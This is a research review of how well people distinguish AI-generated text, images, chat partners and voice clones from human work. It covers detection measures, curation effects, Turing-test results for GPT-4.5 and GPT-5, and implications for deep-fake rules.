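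The share fooled has its own weakness, since it changes with people's general level of suspicion. In *Testing Human Ability To Detect Deepfake Images of Human Faces* (2022), advice on spotting fakes led people to call more images fake, so they did better on the deepfakes and worse on the real faces. The best safeguard is to report how often people believe the authentic items as well. In *As Good as a Coin Toss*, people accepted 61% of the synthetic items and 65% of the authentic ones, so the synthetic items were nearly as believable. Had they accepted 98% of the authentic items instead, the share fooled would still have been 61%, but the synthetic items would have been noticeably less convincing than the authentic ones.

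These formulas also show why scores from different tasks can't be compared directly. Groups one and two both score 65% on single items, but by Stanislaw and Todorov's conversion they should get about 71% and 74% right in a forced choice. Somoray and colleagues cite a study in which people scored 75.4% in a forced choice and 69.9% when the images came one at a time. Someone with no bias who gets 70% of single items right should get about 77% of pairs right, so the higher score doesn't show that seeing pairs made people better at telling the images apart.

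The conversion assumes that impressions of both kinds of item follow normal curves with the same spread. If they don't, d′ will vary with people's bias, which researchers can detect if people give ratings but not if they only answer yes or no. Also, z is infinite at 0% and 100%, which people often reach in short tests. A common remedy is to add half a hit and half a false alarm to each person's results, and one item to each total. Someone who catches nine of nine AI videos then counts as having caught 9.5 out of 10.

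*Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) uses this correction and reports all the main measures for a test with 18 videos per person. Average accuracy was 62%, d′ was 0.66, and c was 0.024, so people barely favored either answer. Individual accuracy ranged from 22% to 100%, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. Luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 11 points if everyone had the same 62% chance of getting each video right, so a high score on a test this short is weak evidence that someone is good at spotting AI.

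Even a forced choice can produce different results depending on the wording. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) report experiments in which more than 3,800 people read pairs of answers to questions about short stories, with one answer in each pair from a person and the other from an AI model. With answers from OpenAI's GPT-5, people reached a d′ of 0.77 when asked to pick the AI answer but only 0.27 when asked to pick the human one. The two tasks are logically the same, since identifying one answer identifies the other. A company that wanted its system to look indistinguishable could choose to ask people for the human answer.

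Zhao and colleagues also point out that people may fail either because there is no difference to find or because they miss it. To check, they trained a simple statistical model on features such as length, typing errors and punctuation, and it separated GPT-5's answers from human ones with about 92.5% accuracy. The text therefore contained clues that most readers made little use of. A low d′ shows that these particular readers had trouble telling these texts apart, even if the texts differ in detectable ways.

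### When AI items are rare

Experiments often use an even mix of AI pictures and photographs, but a news feed may have a different mix. Suppose group one looks at 1,000 pictures, of which only 100 come from AI. With a hit rate of 70%, the group correctly identifies 70 of them. With a false-alarm rate of 40%, it also labels 360 of the 900 photographs as AI. Only 70 of its 430 "AI" verdicts are therefore right, or about 16%. In an even mix, about 64% would be right.

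Group two would identify only 45 of the AI pictures but would mislabel only 135 photographs as AI, so 25% of its "AI" verdicts would be right. Overall accuracy, which was equal for the two groups in the even mix, would be 61% for group one and 81% for group two.

*Precision* is the share of "AI" verdicts that are right. It can be high even when people miss most of the fakes. Somoray and colleagues cite a study with a precision of 81% and a hit rate of only 38%. Precision matters most if a platform relies on users to report AI content, because at a precision of 16%, most of the pictures it checked would be real photographs. If people keep the same cut-offs, the share fooled stays at 30% for group one and 55% for group two however rare the AI pictures are. But their cut-offs might change, since someone who rarely sees a fake has less reason to suspect the next picture.

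### Which items, and which people?

An experiment also needs human or authentic items for comparison, and the choice of these items can change the result even if the AI items stay the same. Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, took 149 real photographs from the internet, verified them using details such as the date, photographer and publisher, and then generated AI images of similar scenes. Without matched scenes, people could soon learn to answer from the subject alone, for example if all the AI images showed astronauts and all the photographs showed weddings. Even with matching, the share of people who correctly identified a photograph as real ranged from 28% to 92%, depending on the photograph. A researcher who happened to choose mostly strange-looking photographs would get a high false-alarm rate and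 could report that people had trouble telling AI images from real ones.

The AI items may not be typical either. *Curation* means selecting the most convincing AI outputs before showing them, and it lowers people's accuracy. Kamali and colleagues made more than 3,000 images and kept 450, leaving out those they thought looked artificial at first glance. They then excluded from their main analysis any image identified correctly in more than 90% of responses. They wanted to study difficult cases, so their average accuracy doesn't apply to the generators' ordinary output. For a law on deep fakes, curated images may be the right ones to test, because a forger will also throw away the bad attempts. If a duty applies to a whole system, the test needs an unselected sample.

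Instructions can affect how well people tell a chatbot from a human, much as curation does for images. Jones and Bergen had GPT-4.5 play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. They chose this character and their two main models after trying five prompts and seven models. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games when it played this character, but in only 36% when it received minimal instructions to convince them that it was human. Whether people can tell GPT-4.5 from a human therefore depends on its instructions, and a regulator would have to decide which ones to test.

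The number of different items matters as much as the number of people. In the study by Kamali and colleagues, between 32% and 99% of responses correctly identified an AI image, depending on the image. When the researchers produced 12 new images with one generator and one prompt, accuracy still ranged from 42% for the most convincing image to 83% for the least. Someone who tested only one of these images could conclude that people do worse than guessing or that they are rarely fooled, depending on the image chosen.

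Adding participants can't make up for testing too few pictures. Suppose people recognize a generator's pictures as AI-made 75% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points from picture to picture. A researcher who shows five randomly chosen pictures to 10,000 people will learn almost exactly how often people recognize those five. But the average for the five pictures will typically miss the generator's true average by about 7 points, and about one time in twenty it will miss by more than 13. Another 10,000 people would barely reduce this error, while using 100 pictures would typically bring it down to 1.5 points.

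Psychologists have long known about this problem. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, a paper on brain imaging, observes that most researchers would distrust a comparison between two groups of five very different people, yet many make essentially the same mistake with the items they show. *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?*, a statistics tutorial, recommends a method that treats both the people and the items as samples from larger populations, so the result includes the uncertainty about the items. This method is unnecessary if a court wants to know about one particular picture, because that picture isn't a sample of anything. The researcher only needs to show it to enough suitable people.

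Finding suitable people to test is also a problem. Kamali and colleagues drew their 50,444 participants from visitors to a public website where people could test how well they spot AI images. The visitors came from 165 countries, but the researchers didn't record their ages, so the results can't show how often the images would fool children or elderly people, whom the European guidelines on deep fakes mention.

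In Jones and Bergen's five-minute test, online workers picked Meta's Llama 3.1, playing the same character as GPT-4.5, as the human in 65% of games. Undergraduates picked it in 45%, which was too close to 50% to rule out guessing. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* suggests that the students may have done better because they could ask each other about campus life. If so, the result depended partly on what the interrogators had in common with the human in the test.

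## Can people tell AI text from human text?

People asked whether a person or an AI system wrote a finished text usually do little better than guessing, though a few have been right almost every time. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026), the newest synthesis of the evidence, is a systematic review that covers 30 studies from 2025 and 2026. Of these, 21 are about text, and they provide 24 estimates of accuracy because three of them tested people under two sets of conditions. Only two of the 24 estimates are clearly above chance.

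Ramos didn't pool the results into one average because the studies differed too much in their designs, participants and materials. The texts include restaurant reviews, radiology reports, exam questions for doctors and a training plan for a half-marathon, so an average would mostly reflect which kinds of text researchers chose. One of the two estimates above chance comes from Szabó and colleagues (2026), whose 576 Hungarian-speaking readers correctly identified the author of a story 66% of the time. The other comes from Kober and colleagues (2026), who tested 21 women on conversations. Accuracy was 85% when the women knew in advance that their partner might be a chatbot, and 52% when they didn't.

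Two out of 24 is a less poor result than it sounds, because Ramos used a strict test for whether accuracy was above chance. Ramos calculated the margin of error from the number of raters, as if each had given only one answer, but raters often gave several. In a study of restaurant reviews by Tuomi and colleagues (2025), 80 people made 800 judgments. Under Ramos's method, a study with 17 raters needs an accuracy of about 74% to count as better than guessing, and one with eight raters needs about 85%. A study with two raters can't meet the threshold even if they make no mistakes. Seven of the 21 text studies had fewer than ten raters, so most of those seven had little chance of counting as a success.

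The method also affects some larger studies. Fiedler and Döpke (2025) had 63 university lecturers judge excerpts in the style of German theses. The lecturers correctly identified 57% of the AI texts and 64% of the human ones. Fiedler and Döpke consider this slightly better than chance, but the study isn't one of Ramos's two successes. Being strict makes sense because two raters tell us little about anyone else, however many texts they judge, but failing to rule out guessing doesn't show that people were guessing.

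Small samples don't explain all the poor results. Five of the text studies had more than 100 participants. Apart from the Hungarian readers, those participants did about as well as chance, whether they were judging restaurant reviews (53.2%), social media accounts, medical exam questions or a varied collection of texts.

Ramos may also have missed some studies. The search covered a single database, Scopus, which may lack recent computer science papers and preprints. It returned 22,541 records, and Ramos screened the 1,200 ranked most relevant, stopping after 100 in a row were ineligible. The models in these studies are also older than the publication dates suggest. Two of the 2026 papers tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o, although OpenAI had released GPT-5 the year before.

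### Why the scores differ so much

Accuracy differed widely between two studies of application essays. In Vaccaro and colleagues (2026), 17 members of medical school admissions committees judged personal statements and were right 56% of the time. In Goodman and colleagues (2025), two people who assess applicants to a physical therapy program did a similar task. According to Ramos, they identified AI-generated statements with 97% and 99% accuracy.

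The kind of text and the readers' jobs are nearly the same in both studies, so they probably don't explain the gap of about 40 percentage points. The two physical therapy raters may simply have been unusually good. How the researchers produced the AI statements may also matter. If someone gives a model the same short instruction 50 times, the results tend to share a structure and some stock phrases, which a reader who sees them all can learn to recognize. That would be much harder if each statement came from a different instruction and included a different applicant's life story. Real applicants use a variety of tools and edit the results, so a score based on statements all produced the same way would overstate how well admissions staff do in practice.

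Imitating a particular kind of writer may make AI text harder to recognize. Šindlerová and colleagues (2026) showed 60 trainee teachers a mix of human and AI essays in the style of 17-year-old school students. The trainees' accuracy was 49.9%, almost exactly what guessing would produce. School essays also tend to follow a formula whoever writes them, which gives readers fewer clues. Stories give a writer more freedom, which may have helped the Hungarian readers reach 66%. Or the AI's Hungarian may have been less natural than its English.

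The lowest score in the review comes from Alkhofi (2025), which found that 20 university language instructors had a 28% chance of correctly identifying a machine translation. This score is hard to interpret. The instructors may have been unable to tell machine and human translations apart and called most of them human, or they may have perceived a difference and drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

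### Misleading clues

People often draw the wrong conclusion from real differences between AI and human text. *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2023) examined short online self-introductions. Across six experiments with 4,600 participants, people were 50–52% accurate at telling AI text from human text, according to Dibia (2026) in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*. They tended to treat first-person pronouns, contractions and mentions of family as signs of a human writer, but AI systems use all of these too.

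Quality can also mislead people. Dibia cites an experiment on poetry in which readers were right only 46.6% of the time and rated the AI poems higher than the human ones for rhythm and beauty. Readers who assumed that the better poem was the human one would have done worse than chance. The models in these experiments are now several years old, but the problem persists. Ramos notes that people evaluating personal statements and scientific manuscripts often mistook the AI versions for human work and also thought they were better written.

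People may treat falsehood in news as a sign of AI authorship, which would mislead them when AI-written news is true. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Interrupting the Chain*, collected 2,438 judgments from 504 people, who rated news fragments separately for authorship and truth. Participants recognized 58.6% of the false AI-written fragments as machine-written, but only 44.6% of the true ones. Another possible explanation is that the models wrote less convincingly when they had to invent the news.

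The results of Loth and colleagues are better evidence of how often AI text fools people than of how well people can tell it from human text. At least 2,355 of the judgments were about text from six AI models, so very few were about human-written news. The study therefore provides little evidence of how often people mistake human journalists' work for AI text. None of the models was newer than GPT-4o.

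A clue that works for one model may not work for the next. In forced-choice experiments by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-4's answers to questions about short stories were noticeably longer than people's. Readers asked to pick the AI answer used this clue correctly and reached a d′ of 1.36, compared with 0.77 for GPT-5, whose answers were much closer to human length. The best remaining clues were GPT-5's denser punctuation and people's more frequent typing errors.

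Zhao and colleagues also had GPT-5 judge the same kind of pairs. It relied heavily on punctuation, repetition and typing errors, and reached a d′ of about 2, far above the human readers. But clues like typing errors are easy to fake, because anyone can tell a model to make a few. Readers who learned to look for such clues would be better at identifying AI text when the person who generated it hadn't thought about detection, but could be worse at it when that person had.

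### Do longer texts give the author away?

Longer texts may be easier to identify because they contain more evidence, but experiments have so far provided only weak support for this idea. A favorite phrase or a habit of ending every paragraph the same way might escape notice on one page but become obvious over 50. In a study that Ramos reviewed, however, Jain (2026) gave 20 experienced oral and maxillofacial surgeons full academic manuscripts of about 2,500 words, and they identified the author correctly only 54% of the time.

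Length also made little difference to people reading transcripts of conversations. In *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues showed judges conversations of up to 24 messages, and a smaller set of up to 48. Judges became only slightly better at identifying both humans and AI systems as the conversations got longer. But the strongest language models became less convincing in the 48-message conversations, so some of their habits may take a while to show, and even 48 messages are short compared with a book.

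Dibia looked for signs that people who had read whole books suspected AI had written them. Dibia used an AI model to score the strength of this suspicion in 863 critical reviews (three stars or fewer) of 78 Amazon bestsellers. About 4.4% of the reviews expressed clear suspicion. The share was highest for books about generative AI, at 35.1%, though this was only 13 of 37 reviews. Gardening books came second, at 5.7%.

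Some reviewers seem to have used "AI-generated" to mean that a book was shallow. Others gave concrete evidence, and for a few books several reviewers did so independently. They mentioned pages of what looked like chatbot responses, AI-made pictures, and authors who didn't seem to exist. Longer books give readers more chances to find such evidence, but a careful editor could remove most of it.

These reviews don't show how accurately readers can tell AI text from human text, since nobody knows which of the books AI wrote. Readers who suspected nothing would have had no reason to mention AI, and Dibia looked for suspicion only in critical reviews. The book that attracted the most suspicion still averaged 4.1 stars, even though half of its critical reviews cited AI authorship.

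### When people can ask questions

A person in a live conversation can ask questions to test a suspicion, which made a large difference with older models. Zhang and colleagues found that judges who only read finished conversations recognized 66% of the human contributions and 47% of the AI ones. An earlier version of the paper, by Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues (2022), describes a live test in which each judge questioned a person and GPT-3.5 and then said which was which. The judges were right every time, even though some conversations ended after a single question.

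This comparison isn't entirely fair to the readers of finished conversations, because the live judges could choose the topics and compare a human with a machine directly. But these advantages are no longer enough for people to reliably identify the most convincing systems. Interrogators in Jones and Bergen's three-party test had both advantages, yet they picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games when it played a character, against 36% when it had minimal instructions.

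The character made a similar difference in both groups of interrogators. Online workers chose GPT-4.5 over the real person in 76% of games when it played the character and in 42% when it didn't. The figures for undergraduates were 69% and 28%. Given the number of games, the online workers' 42% is too close to 50% to rule out guessing. So GPT-4.5 often passed as the human even with minimal instructions, and even though interrogators knew one of the two was a machine.

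On this evidence, a provider could hardly rely on the European exception for obvious AI if GPT-4.5 were prompted to pass as a person. The evidence is weaker for an ordinary help-desk chatbot that isn't told to pose as human. Customers may recognize it more easily, but they are also less likely to be looking for signs of AI.

Jones and Bergen later repeated the experiment with 205 online participants and conversations of 15 minutes instead of five. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same character. Interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games, Meta's Llama 3.1 in 56%, and Eliza in 17%. Conversations had a median of 22 messages, up from eight per game in the shorter test, but interrogators still did no better than chance against the two modern models.

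GPT-5's 59% is lower than GPT-4.5's 73%, but this doesn't show that the newer model is worse at imitating people. The GPT-5 conversations were longer, and Jones and Bergen originally chose the character because it worked well for GPT-4.5 and Llama. Even GPT-5 is a 2025 model, so neither experiment shows how well people could tell the models of late 2026 from humans.

Interrogators mostly asked questions that didn't help them much. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, emotions, experiences and the like in 50%, but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most accurate when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried a known trick for bypassing a model's instructions. Few people did this, and those who did may have been better at the task anyway. Someone asking a help desk about a late parcel would have little reason to try either tactic.

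Interrogators most often cited the style of the language or the flow of the conversation as reasons for their verdicts. They were more accurate when they noticed that someone didn't know something any AI would know. Some picked Eliza as the human because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect of an AI. A crude program can therefore pass as human if it doesn't resemble the chatbots people are used to.

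AI systems have also done well in the two-party version, which is closer to an ordinary help-desk chat. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, people judged GPT-4o to be human 77% of the time, compared with 71% for real people. GPT-4o had instructions to play a character, which probably helped a great deal. When Jones and Bergen gave it minimal instructions in their three-party test, interrogators picked it as the human in only 21% of games, about as often as Eliza. In a much larger online game by Jannai and colleagues, more than 1.5 million people had two-minute chats with a person or a bot, and they identified the bots 60% of the time.

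In a group chat, participants also don't know how many of the others are human. Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, randomly assigned 17 people and 19 AI models to chat rooms of four. After three minutes, everyone said which participants they thought were human. People sometimes mistook the models for humans. This setup resembles an online forum more than the three-party test does, but 17 people are too few to give a reliable error rate.

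All these tests measure whether an AI can pass as human. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) tested whether it could pass as a particular person. They built a system that drew on ten years of one researcher's private messages, then had 20 of the researcher's friends and colleagues chat with both the researcher and the system. The friends and colleagues correctly picked the researcher in 13 of 20 rounds (65%), but with so few rounds, it would have taken 15 correct answers to rule out guessing. In ten more rounds, the system competed against a friend who was also imitating the researcher, and people picked the system seven times.

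The rules made the task harder than it would be in real life. Wellyanto and colleagues gave each round a topic, such as rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, to discourage questions that would immediately reveal the answer. In an earlier, all-human part of the study, players who asked unrelated personal questions forfeited the prize for that round. In real life, a person who received a suspicious request for money from someone claiming to be a friend could ask where the two of them had last had dinner.

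## Can people tell AI images from photographs and human art?

People usually do better than chance at judging whether a picture is AI-made, but they seldom do with finished texts. Scores for pictures vary widely. Two experiments on faces made with ChatGPT produced average scores of 43% and 85%, and the difference seems to be largely due to how the researchers prepared the pictures.

### Two large experiments

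Kamali and colleagues collected 749,828 judgments from their 50,444 participants. Of these, 539,749 came from the main phase, which ran from February to June 2024 and used the 450 AI images and 149 photographs, all of people. Participants recognized 76% of the AI images and 74% of the photographs, which gives a d′ of about 1.35. These averages leave out 68 AI images and four photographs that people almost always got right, so participants did somewhat better on the full set.

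Among participants who saw at least ten images, 34% got nine or more of the first ten right. About 1% would do so by guessing. The website revealed the answer after each image, so some participants may have learned as they went. They were suspicious at first, calling 63% of the images AI, but this tendency weakened after a few answers.

In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) analyzed about 287,000 judgments that over 12,500 people made in an online quiz during one week of August 2024. The players were right 62% of the time. About two-thirds of the images came from AI, so answering "AI" every time would have scored about 67%. The players recognized 63% of the AI images and about 60% of the photographs, which gives a d′ of just under 0.6. They could tell the two kinds apart, but much less well than the participants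 in the other experiment.

The quiz included pictures that Kamali and colleagues did not test, such as landscapes and *inpaintings*, in which AI replaces one part of a real photograph. Players recognized fewer than half of the inpaintings. This is a problem for laws on deep fakes, because someone can fake a flood in a town square by having AI add only the water to a genuine photograph of the square.

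The three images that players misjudged most often were all real photographs. Only 12.6% of answers were correct for a photograph of American troops in Afghanistan, in which a fast shutter had frozen a helicopter's rotor blades. A single impossible detail, such as a malformed hand, can show that an image is AI-generated, but a photograph rarely contains a detail that proves it is real. Kamali and colleagues found the same asymmetry. In their study, accuracy reached 99% on the easiest AI image but 92% on the easiest photograph.

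Studies disagree about which subjects are hardest to judge. Players in the Microsoft quiz were right more often about images of people (65%) than landscapes (59%), according to PetaPixel's *A Little Over 50% of People Can Recognize AI Images* (2025). Roca and colleagues suggest that this is because humans are good at recognizing faces. But *As Good as a Coin Toss* found the reverse, with 46.6% accuracy for faces and 54.4% for landscapes, according to Högemann, Betke and Thomas in *What you see is not what you get anymore*.

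Kamali and colleagues conclude that AI images are easier to recognize when the scene is more complex, because there are more places for errors. Their participants recognized 72.7% of AI portraits and 77.2% of full-body pictures, but only 73.4% of candid groups, the most complex scenes, so the pattern is weak. The researchers had also excluded images that looked artificial to them, which may have removed many of the most flawed group scenes.

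### Errors, and the time to notice them

An AI image can contain plain errors that most viewers miss. Kamali and colleagues examined the 218 AI images that participants had found hardest and recorded what was wrong with each. The most common problem, found in 58.7% of the images, was an object that couldn't work or made no sense, such as a guitar with slack strings or a backpack strap that merged into a jacket. Participants who explained their verdicts mentioned such problems in only 21% of their comments. They mentioned anatomical errors in 61%, although only 51.4% of the hardest images had any. The comments covered easier images too, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but people seem to check hands and faces more than objects. An expert who finds a mistake in an image therefore hasn't shown that an ordinary person would notice it.

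More time helps. After each participant's first five images, Kamali and colleagues randomly limited how long the next ones stayed on screen:

| Time on screen | AI images recognized | Photographs recognized |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 72% | 72% |
| 5 seconds | 77% | 77% |
| 10 seconds | 80% | about the same as at 5 seconds |
| 20 seconds | 82% | about the same as at 5 seconds |

Longer viewing helped much more on some images than these averages suggest. Only 27% of people recognized one AI picture at one second, but 70% did at 20 seconds. The share of AI images on which people did no better than guessing fell from 43% at one second to 17% at 20 seconds. Even so, 72% at one second is surprisingly good. It probably helped that participants were watching for fakes and pressed a button when they were ready to look.

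The random limits matter because people who choose their own pace spend longer on difficult pictures. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, set no time limit, and accuracy was 72% for the fastest fifth of answers but 60.6% for the slowest. This difference doesn't show that looking longer made people less accurate. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, slower answers were more often right, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of time either, since careful participants may be better at the task.

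### Picking the best of a dozen

Kamali and colleagues measured the effect of curation in a second phase of their experiment. They took 39 of the AI images they had selected for the main phase and generated at least 11 new versions of each from the same prompts. They used all 482 new images, without selecting among them. Participants found these considerably easier to recognize as AI-generated. The curated originals had been harder to recognize than 84% of the new images.

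Curation made AI images harder to recognize as AI-generated, but the size of the effect depended on the generator. People recognized the new images more often than the curated ones by 7.8 percentage points for Midjourney, 16.9 for Stable Diffusion and 19.0 for Adobe Firefly. Testing only curated images would therefore understate recognition of Firefly's images much more than Midjourney's.

Curation seemed to matter most for the most deceptive pictures. When only 30–50% of answers had recognized the original as AI-generated, accuracy was 31 percentage points higher on the new versions. When more than 80% had, the difference was 4 points. Some of this gap would exist even if the researchers had picked the originals at random, because an image that fools an unusual number of people will usually be more convincing than other images from the same prompt.

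However, selecting a convincing image doesn't take much work. For 21 of the 39 prompts, the best new version was at least as convincing as the image the researchers had originally chosen, so a forger who generates a dozen images and can pick out the most convincing one can often match a team of specialists.

### How much the generator matters

In April 2025, Högemann and colleagues asked 104 German-speaking adults to judge 25 photographs and 25 AI images of landscapes, buildings and interiors. The participants were right 63.7% of the time, recognizing about 68% of the AI images and 59% of the photographs. They recognized 87% of the images from the generator Kolors but only 29% of those from FLUX.1-dev. They were almost as confident about the FLUX.1-dev images as about the others.

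The 29% figure is based on only five images, which the researchers had selected. Högemann and colleagues estimate that their 5,200 judgments contain about as much information as 197 independent ones, because so much depended on the particular picture. This can't explain the whole gap between FLUX.1-dev and Kolors, but the exact figure could easily change with five other images. Knowing which company developed a model also doesn't help much in predicting how often people will recognize its images. Participants recognized 74% of the images from FLUX.1-schnell, which has the same developer as FLUX.1-dev.

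Tan and colleagues tested newer generators with far more images. They collected 200 photographs of the kind people submit in consumer and insurance disputes, such as dented cars, spoiled food and receipts. An AI model described each photograph, and six generators each produced one image from the description. The researchers didn't select among the results. Each of 136 people without forensic training saw ten photographs and ten AI images. Participants were right 64.8% of the time, excluding the 5.4% of answers that were "Unsure".

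Participants recognized 93% of the images from Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Plus and 83.1% of those from Tencent's Hunyuan-Image-3.0. They recognized only 52.5% from OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5, 51% from Black Forest Labs' Flux-2-Max, and 48.5% from Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image. Someone who tested only the Qwen images would conclude that people hardly need labels, and would reach the opposite conclusion from the Gemini images alone.

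Tan and colleagues slightly overstate their results when they describe those for Flux-2-Max and Gemini-3-Pro-Image as indistinguishable from chance. Participants called only 35.8% of the real photographs synthetic, a lower rate than for the Gemini images. The two rates give a d′ of about 0.33, which is low but not zero. False alarms also matter for interpreting the receipt results, because participants seem to have distrusted receipts in general. They recognized 70.9% of the fake receipts, one of the higher rates among the ten categories, but also rejected 51.3% of the real ones, more than in any other category.

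*A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection* (2026) uses images from newer generators, GPT Image2 and Nano Banana2, but it tests detection software, not people. The results from Tan and colleagues are therefore a better guide to late 2026 than the large experiments from 2024, but they probably still overstate how well people can spot AI images. Participants couldn't zoom in, which may have made the task harder, but a real claimant could generate several pictures of a dented car and submit the most convincing one.

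### Two experiments with ChatGPT faces

Portraits have produced the most contradictory results. For *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, the researcher ran captions from real photographs through Midjourney v7 several times and kept the most realistic portraits. The 165 participants correctly identified 52% of the AI portraits and 56% of the photographs, a d′ of about 0.19. The researcher recruited them largely through personal and professional networks, so they probably knew more about AI than most people.

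*Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* reports an average score of 85.2% for 1,664 people judging faces that ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3 produced in July 2025. Participants on phones recognized 88.3% of the Imagen faces and 79.9% of the ChatGPT faces as AI-generated. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed these data in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* and found a d′ of about 2.3 for people in their twenties.

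Kim and colleagues attribute the high score partly to the narrow task, which showed participants one clean portrait at a time. They add that people may be learning to recognize AI images, but they can't test this with their data. They also argue that the portraits weren't trivially easy, since 19 AI models scored from 58% to 93% on the same images. This is weak evidence of how hard the portraits were for people, who may rely on different cues. The practice round may also have helped participants, because it gave them the answers for four images, including one from each generator.

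A third portrait experiment gives reason to doubt the 85% figure. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) also used ChatGPT and took their real faces from the same public collection of Flickr photographs, but their 110 participants were right only 43% of the time.

The most suggestive difference is that Kramer and colleagues edited the AI images by hand, adjusting the brightness, contrast, saturation, color temperature and blur of each one to match the corresponding photograph. In the other experiment, phone users who said they had relied on texture or a painting-like appearance tended to score higher, which suggests that the unedited faces had a recognizable finish. A few minutes of ordinary editing could have removed it. But the experiments also differed in other ways. Kramer and colleagues gave no practice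 answers, used different prompts, and describe ChatGPT as using a separate image model, DALL·E, whereas the other faces came from ChatGPT's built-in generator.

### When fakes look more real than photographs

A score of 43% means that people noticed a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it, as the interrogators did with GPT-4.5. The table compares how often people judged AI images and genuine photographs to be real in the same experiment.

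| Experiment | AI images taken for real | Photographs taken for real |
|---|---|---|
| *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* | 15% | 86% |
| Kamali and colleagues, main phase | 24% | 74% |
| Roca and colleagues | 37% | about 60% |
| *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* | 48% | 56% |
| Tan and colleagues, Gemini-3-Pro-Image only | 52% | 64% |
| Kramer and colleagues, celebrities | 68% | 70% |
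| Högemann and colleagues, FLUX.1-dev only | 71% | 59% |
| Kramer and colleagues, invented faces | 80% | 62% |

The FLUX.1-dev images and the invented faces passed as real more often than photographs did. For the invented faces, d′ was −0.50.

Researchers first noticed this with an older kind of generator, the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces faces while a second learns to tell them from real ones. Högemann and colleagues report that untrained participants in experiments by Nightingale and Farid (2022) scored 48.2% on such faces. That is only slightly below chance, but later studies of GAN faces found a clearer effect, which psychologists call *AI hyperrealism*.

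The usual explanation is that these faces are too typical. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* cites a proposal by Miller and colleagues that GAN faces seem more average, more familiar and less memorable than real ones, and that people mistake these qualities for signs of a real person. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* is consistent with this. It tested faces from diffusion models, which have largely replaced GANs, and participants rated them as slightly more distinctive than real faces and accepted them as real less often. But DALL·E is also a diffusion model, so newer technology doesn't reliably remove the effect.

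Typical faces can't explain the FLUX.1-dev result, since those pictures contained no people. Roca and colleagues suggest that the public has come to associate AI with a polished, studio-like look. If so, people will mistake AI images that look like amateur snapshots for photographs, and professional photographs with dramatic light for AI images. Högemann and colleagues took their photographs from the free stock picture sites Unsplash and Pixabay, which may be why participants rejected 41% of them.

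Laws on deep fakes and intimate forgeries mostly concern real people, so the celebrity experiments by Kramer and colleagues are more relevant than those using invented faces. In the first experiment, 115 participants saw a real or AI-made picture of a named celebrity, usually a Hollywood actor, and were right 52% of the time. Knowing the face well made people more likely to accept a genuine photograph, but no better at recognizing a fake. Accuracy rose to 58% when the picture appeared beside two other photographs of the celebrity that were labelled as real.

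In the last experiment, the pictures had no labels, and participants had to say which of three, if any, was AI-made. They were right 41% of the time. Kramer and colleagues compare this with a chance level of 25%, but half of the sets contained no AI-made picture, so always answering "all real" would have scored 50%. Other pictures help much less as a comparison when viewers don't know which ones are real.

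### Art

Experiments on art mostly test whether people can tell if a human or an AI made a work. Many of the clues that help with photographs are less useful for art. For example, a shadow that falls the wrong way suggests that a photorealistic image is AI-generated, but a painter may have painted it that way on purpose.

Tan and colleagues cite an experiment by Rueda-Arango and colleagues (2024) in which people recognized AI artworks with moderate accuracy. Mukherjee and Chang cite an accuracy of about 58% for AI art, which is similar to many results for photographs. Like any accuracy figure, this doesn't measure how often people mistake AI art for human work.

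Even a precise figure would matter little for most existing perceptual triggers. The American definition from 2003 excludes paintings and drawings, and an AI watercolor of an imaginary garden doesn't falsely appear to record anything. The figure would matter more to a buyer who wants human work, or to a legislature that wanted to require labels on AI art. An exception is an AI picture that someone presents as a newly discovered sketch by a famous artist. Its authenticity then depends on who made it, and the relevant test is whether people can tell it from that artist's work, which is harder than telling AI art from human art in general.

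## Can people tell AI voices, music and video from real recordings?

Listeners usually recognize AI voices more often than by guessing, but their accuracy is close to chance for the most convincing voice clones. Results for music and video are more mixed. The best-known figure, that 97% of people can't tell AI music from human music, comes from a scoring rule that many people would fail even if they were usually right.

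### Whose voice, and is it real?

A voice clone imitates a particular person, so a listener can ask both whether the speaker is that person and whether the voice is real. The answers can differ. A clone of someone's sister may sound just like her and still seem slightly mechanical, while a human impressionist on the phone has a real voice but isn't the person being imitated.

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, put these questions to separate groups. They cloned the voices of 220 people living in the United States with a cheap tool from ElevenLabs. In the identity task, 304 participants heard two clips with different words and said whether the same person was speaking. Nobody told them that some voices might be artificial. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the median participant answered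 "same" 83% of the time. The median was 100% for two real clips of one speaker and 11% for two different people with similar voices. Listeners could therefore tell similar people apart, but they mostly judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person.

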